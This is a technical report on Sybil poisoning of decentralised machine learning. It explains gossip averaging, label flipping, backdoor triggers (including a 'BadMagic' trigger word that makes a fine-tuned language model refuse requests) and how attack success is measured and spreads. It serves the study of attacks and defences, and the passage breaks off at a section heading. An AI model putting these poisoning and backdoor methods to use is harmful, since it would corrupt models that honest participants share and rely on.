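# Sybil poisoning attacks on decentralised machine learning

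## How peer-to-peer training works and where fake nodes enter

In a Sybil poisoning attack, one party joins collaborative machine learning under many false identities and uses them to corrupt the other participants' models. This report covers the attack in decentralised systems, where participants train on their own data and exchange models directly, with no central server. Nobody sees all the models. Each participant regularly averages its own model with those its neighbours send, and the attacker's corrupted model spreads through this averaging.

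### Training with and without a server

A machine-learning model, say a neural network that classifies images, is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent improves them step by step. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's answers are on a small batch *b* of examples, and the gradient of ℓ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program moves the parameters *w* a little the other way:

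$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of each gradient descent step. Gradient descent fits false labels as readily as true ones, so the quality of the trained model depends on its training examples.

Usually all the examples sit in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people would rather not upload, such as the photos and typed messages on their phones. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, or clients. Each client takes some gradient steps on its own data and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them:

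$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples at client *k* and *n* the total, so a client with more data counts for more.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often doesn't give a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers, each on 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two classifiers started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. This is why each round of federated learning starts every client from one shared model.

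The server is a weak point, though. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) that every model passes through the server's internet connection and memory, and that training stops if the server fails. Decentralised learning removes the server. The standard algorithm comes from Lian, Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to speed up training, in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017). A server's traffic grows with the number of participants, while a node in a peer-to-peer network exchanges models only with its neighbours, however large the network becomes. On slow connections, their method ran up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralised training. Their analysis assumes that every node follows the algorithm.

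### One round at one node

A node is one participant, with its own data and its own copy of the model. In round *t*, node *i* holds the parameters $\theta_i^t$ and does the following.

1. It runs gradient descent on its private data, which gives an intermediate model $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$.
2. It sends that model to all its neighbours and receives theirs. The data stay where they are.
3. It replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and the received ones:

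$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} w_{ij}\, \theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

N(i) is the set of node *i*'s neighbours. The mixing weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that node *j*'s model receives in node *i*'s average, and the shares add up to one. Node *i* starts the next round from this averaged model. Some versions average first and train afterwards, or do both at once. Lian and colleagues found that these variations make no difference to their theory.

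Papers set the mixing weights differently. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, use equal shares, so a node with *d* neighbours gives each model 1/(*d* + 1). Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}$$

for neighbours with $d_i$ and $d_j$ links, and the node's own model gets whatever is left. Take a node whose only neighbour is a hub with nine links. With equal shares, the hub's model makes up half of the small node's average. Under the second rule it makes up a tenth, and the small node keeps nine tenths of its own model. A third convention, in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), uses a coefficient β that runs from 0 (ignore the neighbours) to 1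 (replace the local model with the neighbours' mean). On a ring, β = 2/3 comes to the same thing as equal shares.

The second rule is symmetric: two neighbours give each other the same weight. An averaging step therefore doesn't change the mean over the whole network. If the nodes stopped training and only averaged, they would all converge on that mean, provided the network is connected and everyone is honest. According to *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), the remaining disagreement shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round, and the factor depends on the pattern of links. This repeated averaging is called gossip averaging.

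Federated learning fits the same formula. *DICE* (2025) points out that with *n* nodes and every weight equal to 1/*n*, each node ends the round with the same average that a server would have computed. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that if a server fails to filter out a poisoned model, it affects everyone after one round, whichever client sent it. In a sparse network, the poisoned model has to spread from node to node, so the sender's position matters.

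Averaging lets a node benefit from data it has no access to, but Biswas and colleagues observe that averaging can also give the node behaviour it never trained for.

### The shape of the network

The pattern of links that decides which nodes exchange models is the network's topology. Two nodes with a link between them are neighbours, a node's degree is its number of neighbours, and the distance between two nodes is the smallest number of links on a path from one to the other. A model's influence moves one link per round, so it needs at least five rounds to reach a node at distance five. Five topologies recur in the experiments:

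- In a complete network, every node is a neighbour of every other.
- In a ring, each node has exactly two neighbours.
- In a random (Erdős–Rényi) network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link.
- A small-world (Watts–Strogatz) network consists mostly of tight local clusters, with a few long-range links that keep distances short.
- A scale-free (Barabási–Albert) network has a few hubs with very many links, while most nodes have few.

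Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, built four of these with 60 nodes each:

| Topology | Links | Mean degree | Mean distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 166 | 5.5 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Small-world | 360 | 12 | 1.88 | 3 |
| Scale-free | 576 | 19.2 | 1.68 | 3 |
| Complete | 1,770 | 59 | 1 | 1 |

A ring of 60 nodes would have 60 links, a mean distance of about 15 and a longest distance of 30. The complete network has shorter distances but more traffic. Each link carries a model in both directions, so one round takes 3,540 transmissions in the complete network and 120 in the ring. The networks in the table differ in density as well as shape. The scale-free one has about three and a half times as many links as the random one, so if an attack does better there, the reason could be the extra links rather than the hubs.

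Werthenbach and Pouwelse use another type, the random geometric graph. They place nodes at random, link those that are close together, and then delete links until no node has more than eight.

### Uneven data

If training examples are assigned to nodes at random, each node holds a small but representative sample of the whole dataset. Such data is usually called IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Real participants' data is seldom IID, since one person's phone holds that person's photos. In non-IID data, the nodes' samples differ systematically, and some classes may appear on only a few nodes.

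Most experiments start from a public collection of images and create the unevenness artificially, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. For each class, the experimenter draws one share per node and divides that class's examples accordingly. The parameter α controls how even the shares are. *FedLTLib* (2026) describes a large α as giving nearly equal shares and a small α as leaving some nodes without any examples of certain classes. Werthenbach and Pouwelse use α = 0.1, which makes the shares very uneven.

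Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws a random mix of classes for each client, rather than randomly dividing each class among the clients, and multiplies α by each class's overall frequency. With ten equally common classes, its α = 1 therefore gives a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, compared with 1 in *FedLTLib*'s notation. It also gives every client the same number of images, whereas dividing the data class by class leaves some nodes with far more than others.

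Uneven data across clients can lower a model's accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, over 100 clients. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data. A modified server update raised accuracy to 76.9%.

The Dirichlet method also captures only one kind of difference. Two hospitals may treat the same diseases but use different scanners. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) split an image collection over ten participants by visual appearance, ignoring the labels. The participants averaged 146 on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, compared with 39 for a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 and 6.6 for a random split. Honest participants in a real network may therefore differ more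 than those in most experiments, which would make a malicious model harder to pick out.

### Sybils, attack edges and open networks

A Sybil is one of several fake nodes that the same attacker runs under different identities. To an honest node, it looks like any other neighbour. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present to others. It argues that without a central authority, one entity can practically always pass for several.

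A link between a Sybil and an honest node is an attack edge. Gaucher and colleagues assume that malicious nodes already share all their information, in which case links among Sybils add nothing to the attack. The number of attack edges is separate from the number of Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse measure an attack by its attack edge density φ, the average number of attack edges per honest node. Their standard set-up has 99 honest nodes, a φ of 1, and a limit of eight neighbours per node. Thirteen Sybils can therefore supply all 99 attack edges, and every honest node then has a malicious neighbour.

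Whether an attacker can add thirteen nodes depends on who may join the network. Anyone may join a permissionless network without approval. In *Permissionless Consensus*, a study of blockchains, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) identify three difficulties with such networks: the protocol has no list of who might take part, participants can come and go as they like, and each participant can use any number of identities. These difficulties are logically independent, so a network whose members never leave can still contain many Sybils.

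Peer-to-peer training runs vary in how open they are. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run for a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, to which 330 nodes contributed over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A single gatekeeper program admitted each machine, verified its software and assigned it to a part of the model, although the paper describes the run as permissionless.

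### Fake nodes and captured nodes

An attacker can also take over an existing participant, for example by infecting its device with malware. Researchers call any node that departs from the protocol a "Byzantine node". The term covers both captured nodes and Sybils, but results for one kind do not automatically hold for the other.

Adding a Sybil affects an honest node's average differently from capturing one of its neighbours. Suppose the node has four honest neighbours and gives itself and each neighbour equal weight. If the attacker captures one neighbour, a fifth of the average is malicious and three honest neighbours remain. If the attacker adds a Sybil instead, only a sixth is malicious and all four honest neighbours remain. But the attacker can keep adding Sybils for as long as the network accepts them.

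Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found two separate lines of research on federated learning. Studies of captured devices assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of the participants, because breaking into real devices is expensive. Studies of fake devices assume more than 10%, because one computer can emulate many phones. Mozaffari and colleagues think a share that large is unrealistic for large, well-protected applications such as Google's Gboard keyboard, but plausible for systems built on less secure software. Fake participants are at a disadvantage because they have no genuine data. To get around this, Mozaffari and colleagues capture a few real clients, train an image generator on their data and use its output to supply many fake ones.

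Peer-to-peer studies also consider where malicious nodes sit in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei have the attacker choose among the existing nodes of a fixed network. Some of the earlier experiments they survey start with an honest network and attach extra malicious nodes to it. Syros and colleagues motivate their attack partly with Sybils, yet in their experiments the attacker selects well-placed nodes that are already in the graph. An attacker who captures a hub, or well-connected node, gains links that a Sybil would have to acquire. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that a Sybil can link to any honest node the attacker chooses. Where new nodes cannot do that, findings about captured hubs probably overstate what Sybils could achieve.

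### What a malicious node sends

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and then trains in the normal way. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or edits the parameters directly. Mozaffari and colleagues call the second strictly stronger, and it doesn't even require data. In *MPAF* (2022), the first model poisoning attack on federated learning to rely on fake clients, each of them sends

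$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta^t)$$

where $\theta^t$ is the current shared model, θ′ is a random model that does little better than guessing, and λ is a large number. The update drags the shared model towards the useless one.

Many attacks both poison the training data and alter the resulting update. Syros and colleagues poison part of a node's data, then scale up the update so that it counts for more in the neighbours' averages. Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider only data poisoning and assume that extra identities bring no extra computing power. Their attacker cannot train a separate model for every Sybil, so the Sybils send very similar models.

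Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack, such as *MPAF*, is meant to make the model worse in general. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular error. The main forms are label flipping, which makes the model confuse chosen classes, and the backdoor, which causes the error when the input contains a hidden trigger. Syros and colleagues studied backdoors because ordinary performance measures reveal an untargeted attack, whereas a model with a backdoor can keep its normal accuracy on clean inputs.

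## Label flipping, backdoors and how their success is measured

In both label flipping and backdoor attacks, the attacker starts by editing its own training examples. Let *D* be the attacker's data set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its label. Each attack is a rule that turns *D* into a poisoned set *D*′.

### Label flipping

In label flipping, the inputs stay as they are and only the labels change. The simplest version goes one way. The attacker picks a source class *s* and a target class *t*, and relabels every example of *s* as *t*. The rule, as given in *AntiFLipper* (2025), is

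$$y' = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } y = s \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gave their Sybils images of handwritten 1s labelled as 7s, so that the model would classify 1s as 7s. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, relabelled images of dogs as cats, airplanes as birds and automobiles as trucks. They stress that the attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture, the loss function or anybody else's data, and doesn't alter the training software.

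Werthenbach and Pouwelse swap two classes instead:

$$y' = \begin{cases} t_2 & \text{if } y = t_1 \\ t_1 & \text{if } y = t_2 \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the one-way flip, 1s and 7s both carry the label 7, so a model trained on that data doesn't have to distinguish them. With the swap, the model still has to distinguish the two digits, but it learns to give each one the other's label.

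Both of these are targeted attacks. For an untargeted one, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, move every label up by one. With *P* classes numbered from 0,

$$y' = (y + 1) \bmod P$$

so 0s become 1s, 1s become 2s, and 9s become 0s. No example keeps its correct label.

The shift can push accuracy well below the level of guessing. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the MNIST digit collection using ten nodes, and it reached 95.39% accuracy without an attack. Under the shift, accuracy fell to 26.05% with plain averaging and 0.24% with one rule for discarding suspicious models. Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so a model with 0.24% accuracy must still recognise most digits, and presumably labels each one as the next digit up. Under a different attack, several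 defences ended at 9.8%, which is the score a model would get by answering 0 every time, because 9.8% of the MNIST test images are 0s.

### Backdoors

For a backdoor, the attacker changes both the input and the label. Let τ(*x*) be the input *x* with the trigger added, and let *B* be the part of the data that the attacker chooses to poison. Then

$$D' = (D \setminus B) \cup \{(\tau(x),\, t) : (x, y) \in B\}$$

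Gabrielli and Tolomei use a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. Their attacker adds it to 20% of a malicious node's images and labels all of these 0. Through gradient descent, the model learns to associate the square with the label 0, whatever the digit. The other 80% of the images keep their correct labels, so the model also learns to classify digits normally when there is no square.

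Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, define the result by two conditions on the finished model *f*:

$$\Pr[f(x) = y] \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[f(\tau(x)) = t] \approx 1$$

A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, which hides the backdoor in ordinary tests, and gives the attacker's chosen output on inputs that contain a trigger, which makes the backdoor useful to the attacker. Someone has to add the trigger to an input before the backdoor causes an error. Label flipping doesn't require a trigger. After a successful flip, a digit classifier may label anyone's ordinary 1 as a 7.

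The size of *B* varies widely. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for peer-to-peer training, poisons 25% of each malicious node's data. Syros and colleagues poison half of it for simple greyscale images and 0.5% for CIFAR-10. In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's formula, *B* is the whole of *D*. Taken literally, this means every example the attacker's model trains on has the label *t*, so the model would not learn to output *t* only when the trigger is present. Normal behaviour on clean images would then have to come from averaging with honest models.

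In language models, the trigger is a word rather than a pixel pattern. Biswas and colleagues insert the invented word "BadMagic" at a random place in some instructions and replace the answers with a fixed refusal. A model that learns this backdoor refuses any request containing the word. Because ordinary chatbots also refuse some requests, the backdoored model can be mistaken for a cautious one.

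A fixed patch is the simplest kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues test a variant in which the malicious nodes split the trigger into pieces and each trains on its own piece. This would suit an attacker with many Sybils, but it requires preparing and training on different data for each one, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse's attacker lacks the resources to do. Other attacks compute a trigger that is especially hard to filter out. Bouchiha and colleagues ran three attacks against 13 defences on two image datasets, with data spread evenly. The two attacks with computed triggers averaged 57% and 33% success, and the one without averaged 22%. Fixed triggers such as the white square were generally weaker in their set-up, so experiments that use only fixed triggers probably understate what a capable attacker could do.

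### Why honest data opposes label flipping but not a backdoor

Suppose Sybils are training a model to classify 1s as 7s. Every honest node with pictures of 1s counteracts them, because its own training raises the model's score for 1 on those pictures. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) traces the conflict to the parameters that feed the model's outputs for the source and target classes (here 1 and 7), where honest and malicious gradients serve contradictory goals.

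The attacker therefore has to outweigh the honest influence on one class, which may be much smaller than the honest influence on the whole model. Fung and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which each of ten honest clients held examples of a single digit. Only one client had correctly labelled 1s, and two Sybils were enough to make the shared model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

Honest training does not counteract a backdoor in the same way. An honest node has correctly labelled images of the digits it holds, but none with the white square. Two models that behave identically on clean images have the same loss on honest data, however differently they treat images with the trigger, so gradient descent on that data does not favour the model without the backdoor. Werthenbach and Pouwelse give this as the main reason why backdoor success gradually rose under their defence, even though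 the defence suppressed label flipping.

Tolpegin and colleagues showed that honest data can quickly undo label flipping once the attackers leave. They ran federated learning with 50 participants for 200 rounds and let the malicious ones take part only in the first 75. The model got worse at recognising the source class during those rounds but soon recovered, and in most runs it ended up about as good as an unpoisoned model. In a separate set of runs, the attackers stayed until the end. The server picked five participants per round, so only some of these runs had a malicious participant in the final round. In those runs, the share of source-class images that the final model classified correctly was on average 12 percentage points lower than in the others on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

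Backdoors can last longer, but not all do. Bouchiha and colleagues switched their attacks off after a fixed number of rounds. On one collection of handwritten characters, the success rate stayed near 100% for the whole 49-round window under some defences, while on MNIST nearly every defence removed the same kind of backdoor immediately. Training on clean images can shift the parameters a backdoor depends on, and averaging with clean models dilutes it, so honest nodes may weaken it, but only as a side effect.

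Uneven data should help label flipping, because fewer honest nodes then hold the class under attack, but its effect on backdoors is less clear. Werthenbach and Pouwelse found more successful label flips on more uneven data, but no such trend for backdoors. Syros and colleagues found that their backdoor did succeed more often as the data became more uneven, and they attributed this to fewer honest nodes having enough correctly labelled examples of each class. However, Werthenbach and Pouwelse ran their comparison with their defence switched on, while Syros and colleagues used plain averaging and an attacker who multiplied its updates by ten. The lack of a trend in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that honest data makes no difference to backdoors in an undefended network.

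### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge the models on a test set *T* that no node has trained on. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that node *i*'s model $f_i$ gets right:

$$\text{ACC}_i = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : f_i(x) = y\}|}{|T|}$$

The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer. For a one-way flip, only test images of the source class matter:

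$$\text{ASR}_i^{\text{flip}} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : y = s,\ f_i(x) = t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in T : y = s\}|}$$

Fung and colleagues define attack success as the proportion of 1s that the final model classifies as 7s. When an attack swaps two classes' labels, Werthenbach and Pouwelse count the images from both classes that the model assigns to the other class.

Tolpegin and colleagues instead use recall, the share of a class's test images that the model labels correctly. Recall falls even when the model gives an image a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted, so it measures damage to the class rather than the attacker's control over the answer. It shows this damage much more clearly than overall accuracy does. When 40% of the participants relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell to zero, but accuracy over all ten classes only fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. With a hundred classes, losing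 one would reduce overall accuracy even less.

For a backdoor, the experimenter adds the trigger to test images and counts how many get the target label. Definitions differ on whether to include images that belong to the target class anyway. Gabrielli and Tolomei leave them out:

$$\text{ASR}_i = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : y \neq t,\ f_i(\tau(x)) = t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in T : y \neq t\}|}$$

Werthenbach and Pouwelse's score is the accuracy on the transformed test set, in which every image has the trigger and the label *t*. Images that already belong to class *t* therefore count as successes when the model classifies them correctly. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, so a perfect model without a backdoor would score 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021) notes that a defence can at best reduce the success rate to the target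 class's share of the attacked images. Many definitions don't specify whether images from the target class count. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), for instance, refers only to the proportion of triggered samples that the model classifies as the target.

If the model always recognises the target class, converting between the two definitions is simple for ten equally common classes:

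$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \text{ASR}$$

Including the target class raises a success rate of 50% to 55%, and one of 2% to 11.8%. The choice therefore mainly matters when judging a claim that a defence has almost eliminated an attack. Sometimes the results indicate which definition was used. Sun and colleagues report backdoor success as low as 0.5% on digits alongside 96% clean accuracy, so they must have excluded the target class. In Bouchiha and colleagues' main comparison, none of the 78 scores on CIFAR-10 is below 12.8%, which may mean that they included it.

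### Which nodes, which round, compared with what

In peer-to-peer training, each node has its own model, which changes every round, so researchers have to choose which scores to report.

| Source | What counts as success | Nodes | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 1s that the model reads as 7s | One shared model | End of training |
| Werthenbach and Pouwelse | Altered test images with the attacker's label, target class included | Mean over honest nodes | Every round, just after averaging |
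| Syros and colleagues | Triggered images with the target label | Mean over all participants | When clean accuracy reaches set levels |
| Gabrielli and Tolomei | Triggered images with the target label, target class left out | Mean over honest nodes | Final round |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | Triggered images with the target label | Worst honest node | Peak and end of training |
| Biswas and colleagues, language models | Triggered instructions that the model refuses | Mean over the attacker's neighbours, and worst honest node | Mean of the last three rounds for the neighbours |

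Take a network with ten honest nodes, two of which are neighbours of a Sybil. Suppose the backdoor works on 90% of triggered images at those two nodes and on 5% at the other eight. The mean success rate is

$$\frac{2 \times 90\% + 8 \times 5\%}{10} = 22\%$$

Two nodes in this network have a working backdoor and eight are practically clean, so none is close to the mean of 22%. If every node were at 22%, the mean would be the same, but the attacker could not rely on the backdoor anywhere. The mean also depends on the size of the network. Adding 90 distant nodes at 5% would lower it to 6.7%, although nothing would change for the two nodes next to the Sybil.

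An average over all honest nodes can greatly understate an attack's success among the attacker's direct neighbours. *Your Neighbors Know* reports that one attacker among 16 nodes achieved an average success rate of over 60% across all honest nodes and over 80% across its direct neighbours. An average over all participants, as in Syros and colleagues' work, can also overstate success if it includes the attacker's nodes. Three such nodes in a network of 60 can add five percentage points.

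The alternative is to report the result for the worst-affected honest node, as *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) does for both attack success and test error. This detects the attack on the two victims in the example. But a maximum does not show how far the backdoor has spread, and it tends to rise with the number of nodes because an outlier becomes more likely. Reporting both the mean and the maximum, preferably with a breakdown by distance from the attacker, avoids most of these problems.

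The worst node's clean accuracy also matters, because a defence that rejects too many models can cut a node off from data it needs. Bouchiha and colleagues tested a defence that limited a backdoor's success rate to 7.3% on traffic-sign images spread unevenly across nodes. Its worst node had 79.5% clean accuracy, compared with 88% to 94% for the worst nodes under the other defences.

The length of an experiment can change the result just as much. Accuracy often levels off while a backdoor is still growing, so a longer experiment makes the attack look stronger. Werthenbach and Pouwelse ran label flipping for 300 rounds and backdoors for 1,450 when they compared data sets. They suggest that honest nodes could stop training once accuracy has levelled off, before the backdoor becomes effective. In the language-model experiments, the success rate stayed near its attack-free level for about half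 of the 24 rounds and then climbed steeply, so a 10-round experiment would have missed the attack.

Syros and colleagues report attack success at fixed levels of clean accuracy, such as 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, because operators may stop training when a model is good enough. This measures how dangerous the model is when someone would start using it. Slow-learning networks are exposed to the attacker for more rounds before they are measured, and some never reach the chosen level. Their scale-free network had not passed 0.95 after 200 rounds, so it has no score at 0.97.

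The highest attack success over a whole run can also mislead. Syros and colleagues saw attack success peak early, while clean accuracy was still very low. A model that can barely classify anything may give the target label to many images, with or without a trigger. Bouchiha and colleagues record the peak, the value at the end of training, and the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds until success at the worst-affected honest node falls below a threshold such as 50%. Under most defences, the peak was lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. But the backdoor typically survived for more than 40 rounds, so the peak alone would make those defences look better than they are.

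Each of these scores needs to be compared with one from a run without an attacker, because even an unpoisoned model makes some of the mistakes an attacker wants. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, a model trained without poisoning classified 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds. By the success formula, an attacker who did nothing would score 20% on the first pair and 1.6% on the second. The language model in Biswas and colleagues' experiment refused 5% of triggered requests with no attacker in the network. The 5% at the eight distant nodes in the example above could likewise consist entirely of ordinary errors.

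Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with a no-attack baseline. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' network reached 49.96% accuracy without an attack and 49.06% under the label shift with their own defence, so the attack explains little of the low final accuracy.

### Measuring damage when there is no target

An untargeted attack has no chosen answer to count, so the obvious measure is lost accuracy. Gabrielli and Tolomei train the network twice, with and without the attack, and average the difference over the set *H* of honest nodes:

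$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \left( \text{ACC}_i^{\text{clean}} - \text{ACC}_i^{\text{attacked}} \right)$$

For models that predict a number rather than a class, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* uses the mean squared error of the worst honest node.

Accuracy is a coarse instrument, though. An attack can move a model's parameters a long way before any answer changes. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore also measure model drift, the distance between the parameters a node ends up with under attack and those it would have had otherwise. The two runs start from the same parameters and use the same division of data and the same random choices, so any difference comes from the attack. If $\tilde{\theta}_i^t$ is node *i*'s model at round *t* in the attacked run and $\theta_i^t$ its model in the clean one, the average drift is

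$$D^t = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \tilde{\theta}_i^t - \theta_i^t \rVert$$

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each parameter. If the attack changed one parameter by 3, another by 4 and no others, the drift would be 5.

Drift is useful for studying averaging because both concern parameters directly. When a node averages its neighbours' models, it averages their deviations from the clean run in the same proportions, so one can follow a disturbance through the network without knowing the models' task. The untargeted attack in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments also acts directly on parameters. Each malicious node adds the same random direction to its model every round, scaled to 64 times the length of its own parameter vector when the attack began.

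Drift can't be measured in a real training run, because there is no copy of the model trained without the attack to compare with. The same amount of drift can also mean different amounts of harm, depending on which parameters change. Some can change a lot without affecting the model's answers, while a backdoor may need only a small change in the right ones. Gabrielli and Tolomei use drift to check their theory of how influence spreads, but measure the damage with accuracy and attack success rate.

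## Theory: how poison spreads through a network and what each extra Sybil adds

### The Sybils' share of one average

Take an honest node with *d* honest neighbours and *s* Sybil neighbours, and suppose it gives every model equal weight, including its own. It averages *d* + *s* + 1 models, of which *s* are malicious, so the Sybils' share of the average is

$$\frac{s}{d + s + 1}$$

With four honest neighbours, one Sybil has a share of 1/6 (about 17%), two have 2/7 (29%) and five have 5/10 (50%). Each Sybil adds less than the one before, because it also increases the number of inputs to the average. The first adds 17 percentage points, the second 12 and the fifth fewer than six. Reaching a 90% share would take 45 Sybils.

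The formula changes if nodes fix the weight of their own model in advance. In the experiments of Bouchiha and colleagues, each node by default gives half the weight to its own model and half to the mean of its neighbours' models. If β is the neighbours' total weight, the Sybils' share is β*s*/(*d* + *s*). With β = 1/2 and four honest neighbours, one, two and five Sybils get 10%, 17% and 28%, and their share stays below half however many there are, but the node also learns less from its honest neighbours.

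A small share of the average is little protection against an attacker who edits parameters directly, because the attacker can exaggerate the changes. To shift the average by a given amount, each of the *s* Sybils has to send a model that is off by (*d* + *s* + 1)/*s* times that amount. With *d* = 4, a single Sybil's model has to be off by six times the intended shift, while five Sybils each need only twice the shift. Gaucher and colleagues point out that under plain gossip averaging, one malicious node can drive all the honest nodes to any position. Extra Sybils then mainly make the attack harder to notice, since each can send a more normal-looking model. The share matters more when an attacker only poisons data, because that attacker can't exaggerate at will.

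Only attack edges count towards these shares, because a Sybil with no attack edge can reach honest nodes only through another Sybil. Gaucher and colleagues treat each attack edge as a separate malicious node, since one attacker can send different models to different neighbours.

Capping each node's degree therefore limits what each Sybil can do. If no node may have more than *k* neighbours, an attacker who wants *A* attack edges needs at least *A*/*k* Sybils. The cap also protects honest nodes, but only if honest neighbours already fill some of their places. A node with a cap of eight and four honest neighbours can accept at most four Sybils, which gives them a share of 4/9. If Sybils take all eight places, their share is 8/9.

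All these shares are for a single round. Suppose every honest node has four honest neighbours and one Sybil neighbour, the Sybils always send the same poisoned model, and the honest nodes only average, without training. After one round, a sixth of every honest model comes from the Sybils. In the second round, the honest neighbours' models contain poison too. After *t* rounds, the malicious part is

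$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t$$

which is 52% after four rounds and 84% after ten. More Sybils would speed this up, but even one Sybil in a connected network would eventually replace all the honest models with its own. Only the honest nodes' own training stands in the way.

### Byzantine Placement Influence

When honest nodes have different numbers of malicious neighbours, a single share no longer describes the attack. Gabrielli and Tolomei derived a score, Byzantine Placement Influence, from the averaging step alone, so that they could compare placements of the malicious nodes without training a network for each one. Five malicious nodes among 50 can be placed in about 2.1 million ways, and measuring the model drift for just one placement takes several pairs of training runs.

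Suppose each malicious node takes part in the averaging as usual but adds the same vector α**u** to its model before sending it. The direction **u** has length one, and α is the strength of the attack. In a model of averaging alone, every node's drift is then a multiple of α**u**. Call that multiple $e_i^t$ for node *i* after *t* rounds, and let $b_j$ be 1 if node *j* is malicious and 0 if it is honest. The model that node *j* sends is off by $e_j^t + b_j$: the drift it has already picked up, plus a fresh dose if it is malicious. Node *i* averages these deviations with its usual mixing weights:

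$$e_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(e_j^t + b_j)$$

If *W* is the matrix of mixing weights, this becomes $e^{t+1} = W(e^t + b)$. Nobody has drifted at the start, so $e^0 = 0$. The first round gives $e^1 = Wb$, and the second gives $e^2 = W(Wb + b) = W^2 b + Wb$. Each further round adds one more power of *W*:

$$e^T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t b$$

The entry of $W^t$ in row *i* and column *k* is the share of node *k*'s model that has reached node *i* after *t* averaging steps, summed over all paths of that length. Byzantine Placement Influence is the mean of $e^T$ over the set *H* of honest nodes. With *B* as the set of malicious nodes,

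$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}$$

The result measures accumulated exposure. It isn't a percentage and can be greater than one, because the attacker adds a new dose every round.

The derivation assumes plain averaging on a fixed graph that the attacker cannot alter. Under robust aggregation, the weights would depend on the models a node receives, so *W* would no longer be one fixed matrix. The biggest simplification is to ignore local training, since honest gradient steps respond to the drift and may undo some of it. Gabrielli and Tolomei also assume that the attacker knows the whole graph. An attacker would need that knowledge to find the best set of nodes, but the score for a given set can be calculated without this assumption.

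### Five nodes, one of them malicious

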